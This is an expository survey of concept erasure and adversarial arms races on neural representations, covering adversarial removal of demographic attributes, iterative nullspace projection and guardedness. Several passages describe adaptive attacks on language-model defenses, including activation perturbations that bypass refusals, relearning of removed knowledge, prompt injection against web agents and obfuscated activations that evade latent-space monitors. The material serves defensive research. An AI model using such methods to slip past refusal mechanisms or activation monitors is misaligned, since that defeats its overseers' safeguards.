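# Arms races between representation-level defenses and adaptive adversaries

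## What is defended, who attacks, and what counts as a round

Representation-level defenses are safeguards that act on the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output, whereas filters inspect what a user types or what the model answers. Some of these defenses change the numbers, for instance by deleting whatever in them reveals a person's gender. Others train the network to keep behaving well when someone disturbs the numbers. Attackers look for what each new defense missed, defenders close the gap, and the exchange comes to resemble an arms race. It is hard to discuss whether such a race ends, and who wins, without a few distinctions that are easy to blur.

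### Representations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into words and word fragments and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each of them at every layer. These vectors are the model's representations, which researchers also call activations. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) presents a method for removing concepts from vectors and uses vectors of 768 to 5,376 numbers.

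A vector is also a point in a space, so the difference between two vectors gives a direction. In 2013 researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". The difference between a male word and its female counterpart is therefore about the same for both pairs, and it is a gender direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the extent to which features behave like directions. Many do in the models that researchers have examined, but there are exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

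Researchers test whether representations carry a concept by training a probe, a second and usually small classifier that predicts the concept from the vectors. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) uses a score of 87.8 as an example and goes through the possible comparisons. The simplest is the chance level, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If nine in ten biographies describe men, a probe that scores 90% at predicting gender may have learned nothing.

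The choice of label also affects what a probe finds. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Someone who had tried only the colors would have concluded that the network barely represented the board.

### A small example

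For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies. They deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "mr", then trained classifiers to predict each person's gender from the remaining text. The sample for this test had equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations, so occupation gave no clue to gender and chance accuracy was 50%. A linear classifier given only which words occurred in each biography was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network was right 68.2% of the time. Words like "husband", "mother" and "women" were among the strongest remaining clues.

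That defense edited the text. Concept erasure leaves Nancy's biography alone and tries to change the vector computed from it so that nobody can read her gender there. Two numbers describe how well this worked. Leakage is how far a newly trained probe still beats chance. In the biography study, it would be 15.5 points for the linear classifier and 18.2 for the network. Some papers, including *MANCE*, use "leakage" for the probe's score itself. Control damage is the accuracy that probes for other concepts lose because of the erasure. Low leakage alone doesn't show that the erasure worked well, because replacing every vector with zeros would eliminate leakage but remove Nancy's profession along with her gender.

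### Why "the concept is gone" needs a class of predictors

Gender may still be in the vector even if a fresh probe now scores at chance. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In classical information theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader with ordinary computing power learns almost nothing from them. The usable information in a vector therefore depends on what its reader can compute.

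The erasure literature builds this into its central term. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call a set of vectors guarded for a concept, with respect to a class of classifiers, if no classifier in the class predicts the concept better than guessing the majority label. *LEACE* (2023) has a more general version, in which no predictor from the class achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, one that ignores the vector. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, express the same idea as a quantity. Let $h_0$ be the lowest average log loss (a penalty for assigning low probability to the true label) that any predictor in the class can reach without seeing the vector, and let $h_1$ be the lowest that one can reach with the vector in hand. The difference $h_0 - h_1$ is the information about the concept that the class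 can use. If it is below a small number $\varepsilon$, the vectors are guarded against that class.

A figure in their paper illustrates this in two dimensions. Four equally large clusters of points sit at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), labeled alternately female, male, female, male. Both genders have the same average position, the origin, and under log loss no linear predictor improves on saying "fifty-fifty" every time. But a predictor that can multiply the two coordinates identifies gender without error, because the product is positive for female points and negative for male ones.

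A claim of linear guardedness has to include the measure used, because the result can depend on it. The points in this example are linearly guarded under log loss but not under accuracy, since a straight line that cuts off one corner labels three of the four clusters correctly, which is 75% accuracy against a chance level of 50%.

The gap also appears with real vectors. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection, a method that removes one linear direction after another. Afterwards, a linear classifier could sort word vectors by gender with 49.3% accuracy, and a small neural network could do so with 85.0%. They also warn that a whole collection of biographies may be guarded while the nurses' biographies, taken separately, are not.

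In practice, researchers have to name a class of functions, train the best member of it they can find, and limit their conclusion to that class. Guardedness against every possible function would mean that the vector and the concept are statistically independent, which nobody can test this way because nobody can train every function. Flexible probes also sometimes score well by memorizing surface patterns, as Belinkov discusses, so their success can overstate what the vectors contain.

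### What an adversary can do

The adversary in the biography example only reads the edited vectors. It receives them with some labeled examples and trains a probe, and the network that produced the vectors never changes.

A stronger adversary perturbs the representations at some layer while the network is running, to push the model toward an answer it would otherwise refuse to give. Latent adversarial training prepares a model for this by training it to behave well under the worst perturbation the trainer can find.

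An adversary who has the weights, the stored numbers that determine what a network computes, can also retrain the network. Retraining on a few examples may restore knowledge that a developer had removed, which researchers call relearning. Relearning is a realistic threat for models that anyone can download, models whose owners sell fine-tuning as a service, and stolen models.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, distinguish attacks on a model's activations or weights from attacks through its input, the only kind available to an ordinary chatbot user. They argue for testing closed models under the stronger attacks too, because nobody can search all possible prompts. Hossain and Kowal (2026), in *TamperBench*, keep the division between weights and activations in a benchmark of 21 open-weight models. A defense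 that stops one kind of attack is not guaranteed to stop another. For example, a proof that no linear probe can read a concept from a vector does not establish what happens when someone trains the network further.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and rounds

Whether an adversary is adaptive is separate from how powerful it is. A fixed attack is designed before the defense or without regard to it, while an adaptive adversary chooses its attack after seeing the defense. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, illustrates the difference. Its non-adaptive attacker shows every agent the same default pop-up and landing page. Its adaptive attacker knows the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules, and may revise the attack over as many as ten rounds of queries, but it has no access to weights or gradients,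 so its powers are still rather modest.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a meaningful test of a defense requires the strongest attacker who knows its design, a long-standing rule in computer security. They attacked 12 published defenses of language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. A low success rate for one fixed attack therefore doesn't show that the defense would stop other attacks.

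A round is one move by the defender followed by the adversary's best new attempt against it. The attempt must be new because the probe that guided an erasure will nearly always fail afterwards, since the defender removed exactly what that probe used. Avitan and colleagues therefore retrain their probe from scratch at intervals, because a new probe can expose what is left after an edit has removed the easiest signal. Several erasure methods alternate between erasing and retraining as part of the algorithm. Each cycle is a round against that type of probe, and a different type of probe counts as a new adversary.

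### Two kinds of contest

In erasure, the defender wants to remove a signal, such as gender from a vector that represents a biography, or dangerous knowledge from a model. The adversary tries to recover it.

Refusal and detection reverse this. A model can refuse a harmful request only if something in its representations marks the request as harmful, and that mark has to survive interference. The same holds for a monitor that watches a model's activations. The adversary wants to remove this signal, or at least hide it from the detector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for Google's Gemini models usefully complement other classifiers in detecting attempts at cyber misuse, but that robustness to unfamiliar kinds of input remains difficult. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) defines obfuscated activations as those that a detector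 scores low even though the concept it looks for is clearly present.

The reversal matters because networks often store a signal in more than one place. Redundancy is the extent to which a signal survives when some of those places are removed, and it varies widely. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the feature that decides between "a" and "an", which is whether the next word begins with a vowel sound. A linear classifier read this feature from the input vectors of three small language models with over 99.8% accuracy in cross-validation. After they removed the single direction that the classifier used, a second linear classifier did no better than chance, and a small neural network stayed close to chance. The feature therefore had almost no redundancy in the input vectors, though the test did not cover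 deeper layers. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that models can still produce the target language after its main direction is removed, and calls the encoding of language partially redundant.

Extra copies of a concept may help the adversary when the defender is trying to erase it, because each one adds work and increases the risk of control damage. But when the defender relies on the concept to trigger a refusal or an alarm, extra copies might serve as backups, provided the refusal or alarm actually uses them.

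### Three candidate answers

An arms race may converge, meaning that after some number of rounds, further rounds no longer change the result for a stated class of adversaries. In an erasure contest, convergence would favor the defender if leakage stayed at zero each time a fresh adversary from the class attacked, with control damage that the defender can accept. A proof covering the whole class would be the best evidence. A flat curve in an experiment is weaker evidence, since the attackers may only have run out of ideas or computing time. A contest has also converged if every new defense ends at the same high leakage, an outcome that favors the attacker.

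Or the adversary may always find the signal elsewhere. Relocation is the recovery of a signal from a part or form of the representation that the last defense left intact, such as another direction or a nonlinear pattern like the four clusters. If the old attack works again with more computing power, the defense was incomplete and the signal was not relocated. No finite series of experiments can establish that the adversary always succeeds, but experiments can show a defense stopping the previous attack, a new attack succeeding by another path, and the same pattern recurring after the next repair. If a class of adversaries stayed at chance level at tolerable damage, that would be evidence against the claim for that class. Both answers can be right about the same vectors if linear probes fail permanently but nonlinear ones still recover the signal.

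The remaining candidate is that the outcome depends on redundancy. Under the same defense and the same adversary, a signal stored once should fall in a round or two, while defeating a widely copied one should take many rounds or cause much more control damage. In refusal and detection, the widely copied signal should hold up. This answer would fail if redundancy made no difference to rounds or damage. It would be true by definition if researchers measured redundancy by counting the rounds a signal had survived, so they need to measure redundancy before the contest starts, for example by counting the separate directions from which a probe can already read the concept.

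## An encoder trained against one opponent and tested by another

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) shows why an erasure needs to be tested with a newly trained probe. The researchers trained one network to classify the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writers' race from a second network. The second network's accuracy fell to chance during training, which suggested that the defense had worked. But when they trained a third network with the same design as the second on the first network's final vectors, it predicted race well above chance.

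### Gradient reversal

The defense has three parts. An encoder $h$ turns a text $x$ into a vector $h(x)$. A task classifier $c$ uses the vector to predict the label that the developer wants, $y$, such as positive or negative sentiment. An adversary $adv$ uses the same vector to predict the attribute that the developer wants to hide, $z$. If $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse, training pursues two goals at once:

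$$\min_{adv}\; L(adv(h(x)), z)$$

$$\min_{h,\,c}\; L(c(h(x)), y) - \lambda\, L(adv(h(x)), z)$$

Training adjusts the adversary's weights to lower its loss and the encoder's weights to raise that loss. The number $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the attribute matters relative to doing the task well.

Networks normally learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then adjusts each weight to lower the loss. This trains every part of the network to lower the loss, so it doesn't directly work when the adversary should lower a loss and the encoder should raise it. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) solved this problem by putting a gradient reversal layer between the two. The goal was to train image classifiers on one collection, such as synthetic pictures, and use them on another, so the encoder had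 to hide which collection an image came from.

A training step starts with the encoder computing a vector, which the reversal layer passes to the adversary unchanged. The classifier and the adversary make their predictions, which gives two losses, and gradients flow backwards from both. The adversary's weights receive the ordinary gradient, so the adversary improves. Before the same gradient reaches the encoder, the reversal layer multiplies it by $-\lambda$. Each encoder weight $\theta$ therefore changes according to

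$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the step. A change that would have helped the adversary now happens in reverse, unless the task pulls harder the other way.

### The test on tweets

For race, Elazar and Goldberg used a corpus of 59.2 million tweets in which an earlier model had inferred each author's race from location and wording. They kept only labels with more than 80% confidence. The label is in fact one of dialect (African-American or Standard American English), so it is unusually easy to infer from text. For gender and age, they used tweets by 436 people whose details annotators had looked up on LinkedIn.

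One task was to predict a tweet's sentiment, which the researchers labeled using emojis that they then deleted. The other was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user, again with the mention deleted. They balanced the data so that chance accuracy was 50% for every label and the task label gave no clue to the attribute.

The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a vector after each word. The final vector, 300 numbers long, was the representation. The adversary was a small network with one hidden layer.

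After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new probe, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and saw the same tweets, but only in encoded form. Unlike the adversary, it started from scratch on the finished encoder, and the vectors did not change while it learned.

Without adversarial training, an attacker could predict race from the sentiment encoder's output with 64.5% accuracy. After 50 passes through the data with adversarial training, the built-in adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, but a fresh attacker reached 56.0%. The defense had removed more than half of the leakage, although the built-in adversary's accuracy indicated that it had removed all of it. With the encoder trained on the mention task, the attacker's accuracy in predicting race fell only from 71.5% to 63.1%.

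The two scores for the sentiment encoder differ by 7.0 points, but the paper's results table lists the gap as 5.0. The table probably counts 49.0% as 51.0%, because reversing every answer would give that score. That reading fits the gaps the paper lists, none of which is larger than the attacker's own lead over 50%.

An attacker trained and tested on the encoder's own training tweets scored 62.2%. It should have scored 50% if the encoder had merely memorized how to clean those tweets. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the attacker scored 59.7%, also above the original 56.0%. The encoder failed against the same type of opponent it had trained against, and the attacker needed no new architecture or extra data.

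### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They gave it more hidden units, raised $\lambda$, or trained several adversaries at once from different random starting weights, in the hope that each would pick up a different aspect of the signal. The table gives the leakage that a fresh attacker found in a selection of these runs, in points above 50%. (The paper uses "leakage" for raw accuracy in some places and for these points in others.)

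| Adversary during training | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One, 300 hidden units, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| One, 500 hidden units | 6.7 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| One, 8,000 hidden units | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| One, λ = 5 | task not learned | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Two | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Five | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

No setting eliminated leakage, and none was best throughout. An adversary with 8,000 hidden units reduced leakage of gender, but for age it left slightly more leakage than using no adversary. The pattern is erratic enough that some differences may be noise between runs. Five adversaries were the most dependable choice, but they lowered sentiment accuracy by 3.6 points compared with undefended training. With ten, the encoder never learned the task. When the researchers made race and sentiment correlate in the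 training data, as demographic attributes and labels often do in real data, five adversaries still left 8.6 points of leakage, and a single larger one left between 13.8 and 19.4.

Several adversaries may all learn the same thing. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) adds a penalty that grows when the hidden vectors of two adversaries overlap, which pushes them to detect the attribute in different ways.

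To find the source of the leakage, Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between an undefended encoder and the one trained against five adversaries. The attacker scored 59.3% with the defended LSTM and undefended word vectors, and 67.8% with the undefended LSTM and defended word vectors, so most of the leakage came from how the LSTM combined words. The word vectors also contributed, and rare words seem to be part of the reason. Tweets whose race label the attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A rare word's vector gets few training updates, so it may retain information about race.

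### Why an adversary at chance is weak evidence

Suppose the representation is a single number, +1 for one group of authors and −1 for the other. The adversary learns that positive means the first group. The encoder then flips the sign, making the adversary wrong every time until it learns the new rule, and then the encoder flips the sign again. Averaged over training, the adversary is right about half the time, but the representation still contains the attribute, and a new probe trained on the frozen encoder can read it perfectly. With a vector of 300 numbers, the encoder has many subtler ways to evade the adversary without removing the attribute.

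Ganin and Lempitsky had said from the start that the adversary's loss measures how similar two sets of vectors are only if the adversary is the best possible one for those vectors. During joint training, the vectors keep changing. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer account of the method, already included a separate check, in which new linear classifiers were trained to distinguish the two sets using half of the vectors and tested on the other half. The classifiers separated the sets less well after adversarial training. But the check didn't become routine. As Elazar and Goldberg point out, Li, Baldwin and Cohn used adversarial training in 2018 to make text representations private and reported only the adversary's accuracy.

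The objective is also flawed. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) illustrates this with an attribute that has three possible values. If the first value is correct, an adversary that assigns probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5 incurs the same loss as one that assigns 0.33 to each. The encoder therefore gains equally from both, although only the first adversary has learned anything about the attribute. The flaw is clearer with two values, because the encoder gains most when the adversary is confidently wrong, and reversing a confidently wrong answer gives the right one.

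They trained the encoder to make the adversary uncertain instead. On a dataset of 1,000 bank customers, a fresh adversary could predict gender with 80% accuracy from the original data, 80.2% after ordinary adversarial training, and 72.7% after training for uncertainty, so only the latter gave any protection. In a tiny linear example, ordinary training also kept cycling without settling, much like the sign flips above.

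It isn't clear which of these faults explains the results on the tweets. Elazar and Goldberg tried periodically restarting the adversary from random weights, and also letting it train for a while before it influenced the encoder. Neither change helped, though one would expect at least some benefit if outdated weights were the whole problem. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because a restarted adversary is weak at first.

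### The 2019 re-examination

A probe can beat chance by exploiting coincidences in one collection of data. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) investigated this for gender and age, using encoders trained on the mention task. They first repeated the experiment and again found leakage, though somewhat less. On 10,000 held-out tweets from the same collection, written by people with no tweets in the training data, attackers on the defended encoders reached 53.45% for age and 53.74% for gender.

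They then applied the attackers to other collections without retraining them. Accuracy for gender was 52.57% and 50.74% on two new sets of tweets. On blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, accuracy for gender and age was between 48.34% and 50.26%, except for age on blogs, where it was 55.12%. More surprisingly, attackers also did poorly on new collections when the encoder was undefended. One could read age with 67.86% accuracy within the original collection, but none exceeded 51.63% on a new one. When 28 volunteers rated the tweets whose writers' gender the attackers had predicted most confidently, the volunteers couldn't reliably tell men from women either.

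In their 2019 paper, Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage consisted of correlations peculiar to one sample, which wouldn't bias the network's decisions on new text. For gender and age, this removes much of the reason to worry about the original figures. But the built-in adversary still missed a signal that the attacker found in the same tweets, whether or not that signal was useful elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues call their results "orthogonal" to the main contribution of the 2018 paper, the finding that adversarial training doesn't always remove an attribute.

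The re-examination didn't cover race, the attribute with the strongest results. The 59.7% on unseen tweets suggests that the signal for race was more than an accident of the training set, but those tweets came from the same corpus, so this isn't the kind of test the 2019 paper calls for.

When an attacker trained on Twitter fails on blogs, this shows only that the rule it learned doesn't carry over. An adversary with labeled blog posts would train a new attacker on them, and nobody in this exchange tried that. The transfer test is the right one for a developer who worries about unfair decisions on new customers, but it is weaker evidence of protection against an adversary who holds labeled examples from the source under attack.

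### The fresh-attacker test in 2026

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) found the same failure in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*. They trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding attributes such as sex, tissue and measuring platform. To make the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two updates the encoder made against it. During training, the adversary's predictions correlated less and less with the true attributes. But a logistic regression, a simple linear probe, still recovered a considerable amount of information about them afterwards, although in most cases less as $\lambda$ rose. Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have had too little capacity, or that some attributes were correlated with age, in which case removing them completely would make the age predictions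 worse.

Other defenses hold up against an attacker they weren't trained against. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) studies networks that compress images or speech for transmission over a noisy channel while erasing a private attribute. The erasure step is refitted repeatedly as the encoder trains. With the encoder frozen, a deeper attacker trained from scratch on separate data reached 57.8% accuracy on a dataset of celebrity faces, and on all three datasets it matched the attacker used in training to within one standard deviation. Compared with repeated erasure, erasing only once, after training, slightly lowered a linear probe's accuracy on the faces (from 53.8% to 50.2%) but lowered accuracy on the intended task much more (from 86.3% to 60.7%). The paper notes that withstanding this attacker doesn't establish robustness to arbitrary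 nonlinear ones.

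## Iterative nullspace projection on word vectors and biographies

In adversarial training, the encoder changes while its adversary is still learning. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in *Null It Out*, alternates between attack and defense. One developer does both, training a linear classifier to predict a concept from fixed vectors and then deleting the direction that the classifier used. The developer repeats these steps on the resulting vectors until new classifiers do no better than chance. Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on gender in word vectors, where an earlier defense had deleted a single direction.

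### One gender direction

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined 300-number vectors that the program word2vec had computed from Google News articles. Simple arithmetic on these vectors solves analogies, and it completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". To locate gender in the vectors, the researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. One direction accounted for much more of the variation in the ten differences than any other, though the differences were not quite parallel.

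Their defense removed the component along this direction from every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse". It also adjusted pairs of gendered words so that each neutral word was equally close to both words in a pair. For example, "babysit" would be as near to "grandfather" as to "grandmother".

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender also affects how neutral words relate to each other. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of this indirect bias survived the defense. They took the 1,000 words that leaned most strongly toward "he" or "she" in the original vectors and clustered the defended versions into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the words' original leanings with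 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the defense.

They also trained a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, a nonlinear classifier that compares each new vector with its training examples by distance. After training on 1,000 words, it predicted the gender leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the defense. Against another defense, which trained new word vectors to concentrate gender information in one coordinate that could be removed, the same attack reached 96.5%.

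This is a clear case of relocation. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Deleting one of 300 directions hardly changes most distances between words, so words that had the same gender association stay close together.

### The algorithm and its guarantees

INLP learns its directions from labeled examples, so nobody has to guess which word pairs matter. For an attribute with two values, a linear classifier has one vector of weights. Scale that vector to length 1 and call it $w$. The classifier's score for a vector $x$ depends only on $w \cdot x$, the component of $x$ along $w$. The defender subtracts that component:

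$$Px = x - (w \cdot x)\,w, \qquad P = I - ww^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged.

If $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, the component of $x$ along $w$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the defender subtracts $2w = (1.2, 1.6)$ and gets $(0.8, -0.6)$. The classifier's score for the new vector is $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. Every other vector also scores zero after the same procedure, so the classifier gives the same answer for all of them. The vectors with a score of zero form the classifier's nullspace, and $P$ moves each vector to the nearest point in it.

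In this example, all the projected vectors lie on one line. A second classifier could only use a vector's position along that line, and removing that too would leave only zeros. Vectors with 300 numbers allow many more rounds.

For attributes with two values, Ravfogel and colleagues prove several properties of the process, including that each new classifier is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so it uses none of the directions the defender has already deleted. The proof assumes a convex loss and training by stochastic gradient descent from weights of zero. Each training step then adds a multiple of a training vector to the weights. Since the training vectors all lie in the earlier nullspaces, the weights stay in those nullspaces too.

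The order of the projections therefore doesn't matter, and together they project each vector onto the intersection of all the nullspaces. So a later projection never restores a direction that an earlier one removed, which adversarial training doesn't guarantee.

Each round reduces the rank of the data, meaning the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary, by at most one. The reduction is exactly one as long as the new classifier finds something to use, so with vectors of 300 numbers the race must end within 300 rounds. But it might end with every vector at zero, so how early the linear classifiers fail and what else the defender has deleted by then matter more than the guarantee that it ends.

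Another proof shows that a single round changes the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between their components along $w$. Two words that lean equally toward "he" stay exactly as far apart as before, while a strongly male word and a strongly female one may move much closer together. But this limit applies to each round separately, so the permitted changes add up over dozens or hundreds of rounds.

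### Gender in word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues ran their main word test on GloVe vectors, another widely used set, for the 150,000 most common words. They labeled the 7,500 words that leaned most toward "he", the 7,500 that leaned most toward "she", and 7,500 neutral ones. In each of 35 rounds, they trained a linear support vector machine to distinguish the three groups.

After INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male words from female ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. An RBF support vector machine, the type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used to break earlier defenses, did no better than chance, but another nonlinear classifier, a small neural network, still reached 85.0%.

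The clusters also disappeared. The overlap between two automatically found clusters and the gender groups fell from 100%, a perfect match, to 0.31%.

To check whether INLP's advantage came just from deleting more directions, the researchers compared ten rounds of INLP with deleting ten hand-picked directions, each the difference between a pair such as "she" and "he". A linear classifier reached 54.4% accuracy after INLP and 80.7% after the hand-picked deletions. Learning the directions evidently helped, though the comparison may somewhat overstate INLP's advantage. A classifier for three groups can have three sets of weights, so ten rounds may have deleted more than ten directions.

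Much of the bias by association remained after the projection. For each profession, Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbors had originally leaned male or female. The correlation between this count and the profession's own original leaning fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Some of that correlation may be harmless. They point out that "chemist" will have many originally male neighbors because it is close to other scientific words. Even so, chance accuracy for a linear classifier doesn't mean that words have stopped clustering by their original gender leaning.

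Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether INLP had done unintended damage to the word vectors using SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The correlation between those ratings and the similarity of the vectors rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after INLP, even though INLP can only remove information. They found this surprising and suggested that gender might have been distorting the similarities.

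Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions. They repeated the experiment and also tried mean projection, which deletes only the direction from the average male vector to the average female one. This single deletion left the correlation at 0.385, but following it with 34 random deletions raised the correlation to an average of 0.478, close to INLP's result. Even 35 random deletions that didn't target gender gave 0.447. INLP's own scores rose mainly between rounds 8 and 14, when linear classifiers had almost reached chance.

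INLP also disturbed the vectors more than mean projection did. It replaced 43 of the 120 nearest neighbors of 40 random words (three per word), while mean projection replaced 8. First names changed oddly, with the nearest neighbor of "robert" going from "richard" to "pattinson" and that of "sophia" from "anna" to "hagia".

### Biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues then used INLP to make a classifier's decisions less dependent on gender. A typical neural classifier has an encoder that produces a vector and a final linear layer that uses it to make the decision. They left the encoder unchanged, applied INLP to its output, and retrained only the final layer. Linear guardedness is a sensible goal here because only the final layer, a linear classifier, uses the vectors.

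They used a classifier to predict which of 28 professions each person had, based on 393,423 of the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected. For each profession, they computed the true positive rate separately for women and men. For nurses, this rate is the share of actual nurses that the classifier identifies as nurses. Their measure of bias is the root mean square of the differences between the women's and men's rates across all professions. It would be zero if the classifier recognized women and men equally well in every profession.

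Each round trained its classifier on biographies from a single randomly chosen profession, to hide gender within professions as well as across the whole collection. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) formalizes this distinction.

The table gives the results for three ways of turning a biography into a vector: counting its words, adding up word vectors from a program called FastText, and running the text through the language model BERT. The last column shows how closely the gap in each profession followed the share of women in it.

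| Vectors | Gender classifiers | Profession accuracy | Gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

INLP cut the gap roughly in half for FastText and BERT and lowered accuracy by between five and six points. It also did better than removing names and pronouns from the biographies. When De-Arteaga and colleagues did that, the correlation in the last column was 0.71 for a classifier based on word vectors, compared with 0.425 after INLP with the names and pronouns left in.

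The remaining gap could exist even if INLP succeeded at its own task, because a classifier can treat two groups differently without being able to tell them apart linearly. This could happen if one group's biographies are less typical of the profession. Ravfogel and colleagues say that hiding an attribute doesn't in general guarantee equal true positive rates, though in their experiments the rates became more equal as the attribute became better hidden.

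### Tweets, and the cost of a correlated attribute

The biographies have whatever correlation between gender and profession exists on the web. To control the strength of a correlation, Ravfogel and colleagues used the tweets with inferred race labels that Elazar and Goldberg had used. They encoded the tweets with DeepMoji, a network trained on millions of tweets to predict emojis, and classified sentiment with a small network on top. Every version of the dataset had equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and equal numbers with each race label. They varied only the racial mix within each sentiment. In the most unequal version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones had the African-American label.

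| African-American share of happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% → 66% | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 0.45 → 0.15 |

INLP lowered accuracy by one point when race was unrelated to sentiment and by 17 points when the two were strongly correlated. Some of the larger loss is desirable, because the undefended classifier had presumably risen from 76% to 84% by using race as a shortcut, which a fair classifier would have to give up. But accuracy after INLP was 67%, well below the 76% possible without the shortcut, so INLP apparently deleted real information about sentiment too. When race and sentiment are correlated, a classifier trained to predict race also picks up signs of sentiment, and INLP deletes whatever that classifier uses.

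The loss also depends on when the defender stops. In the 80% version, sentiment accuracy barely changed during the first 180 rounds while the gap shrank considerably, but accuracy fell more in later rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues call their stopping point somewhat arbitrary and suggest that developers choose how much accuracy to give up.

### How many directions does gender occupy?

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace. If that were right, gender would be a highly redundant signal. But they based the estimate on how many directions INLP had to delete over its rounds, so it needs an independent test.

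Two papers from 2022 reported results on GloVe vectors that counted against the earlier hypothesis that gender needs many directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that one mean projection reduced linear accuracy on male and female words to 50.6%, a level that INLP needed 14 rounds to reach. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, a team that included three of the people behind INLP, searched for the deletion that would do most harm to the best possible linear classifier. Their paper, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), reports that removing a single direction brought accuracy to almost 50%, while INLP had not reached chance after deleting 20 dimensions. The paper explicitly contrasts this result with the earlier hypothesis.

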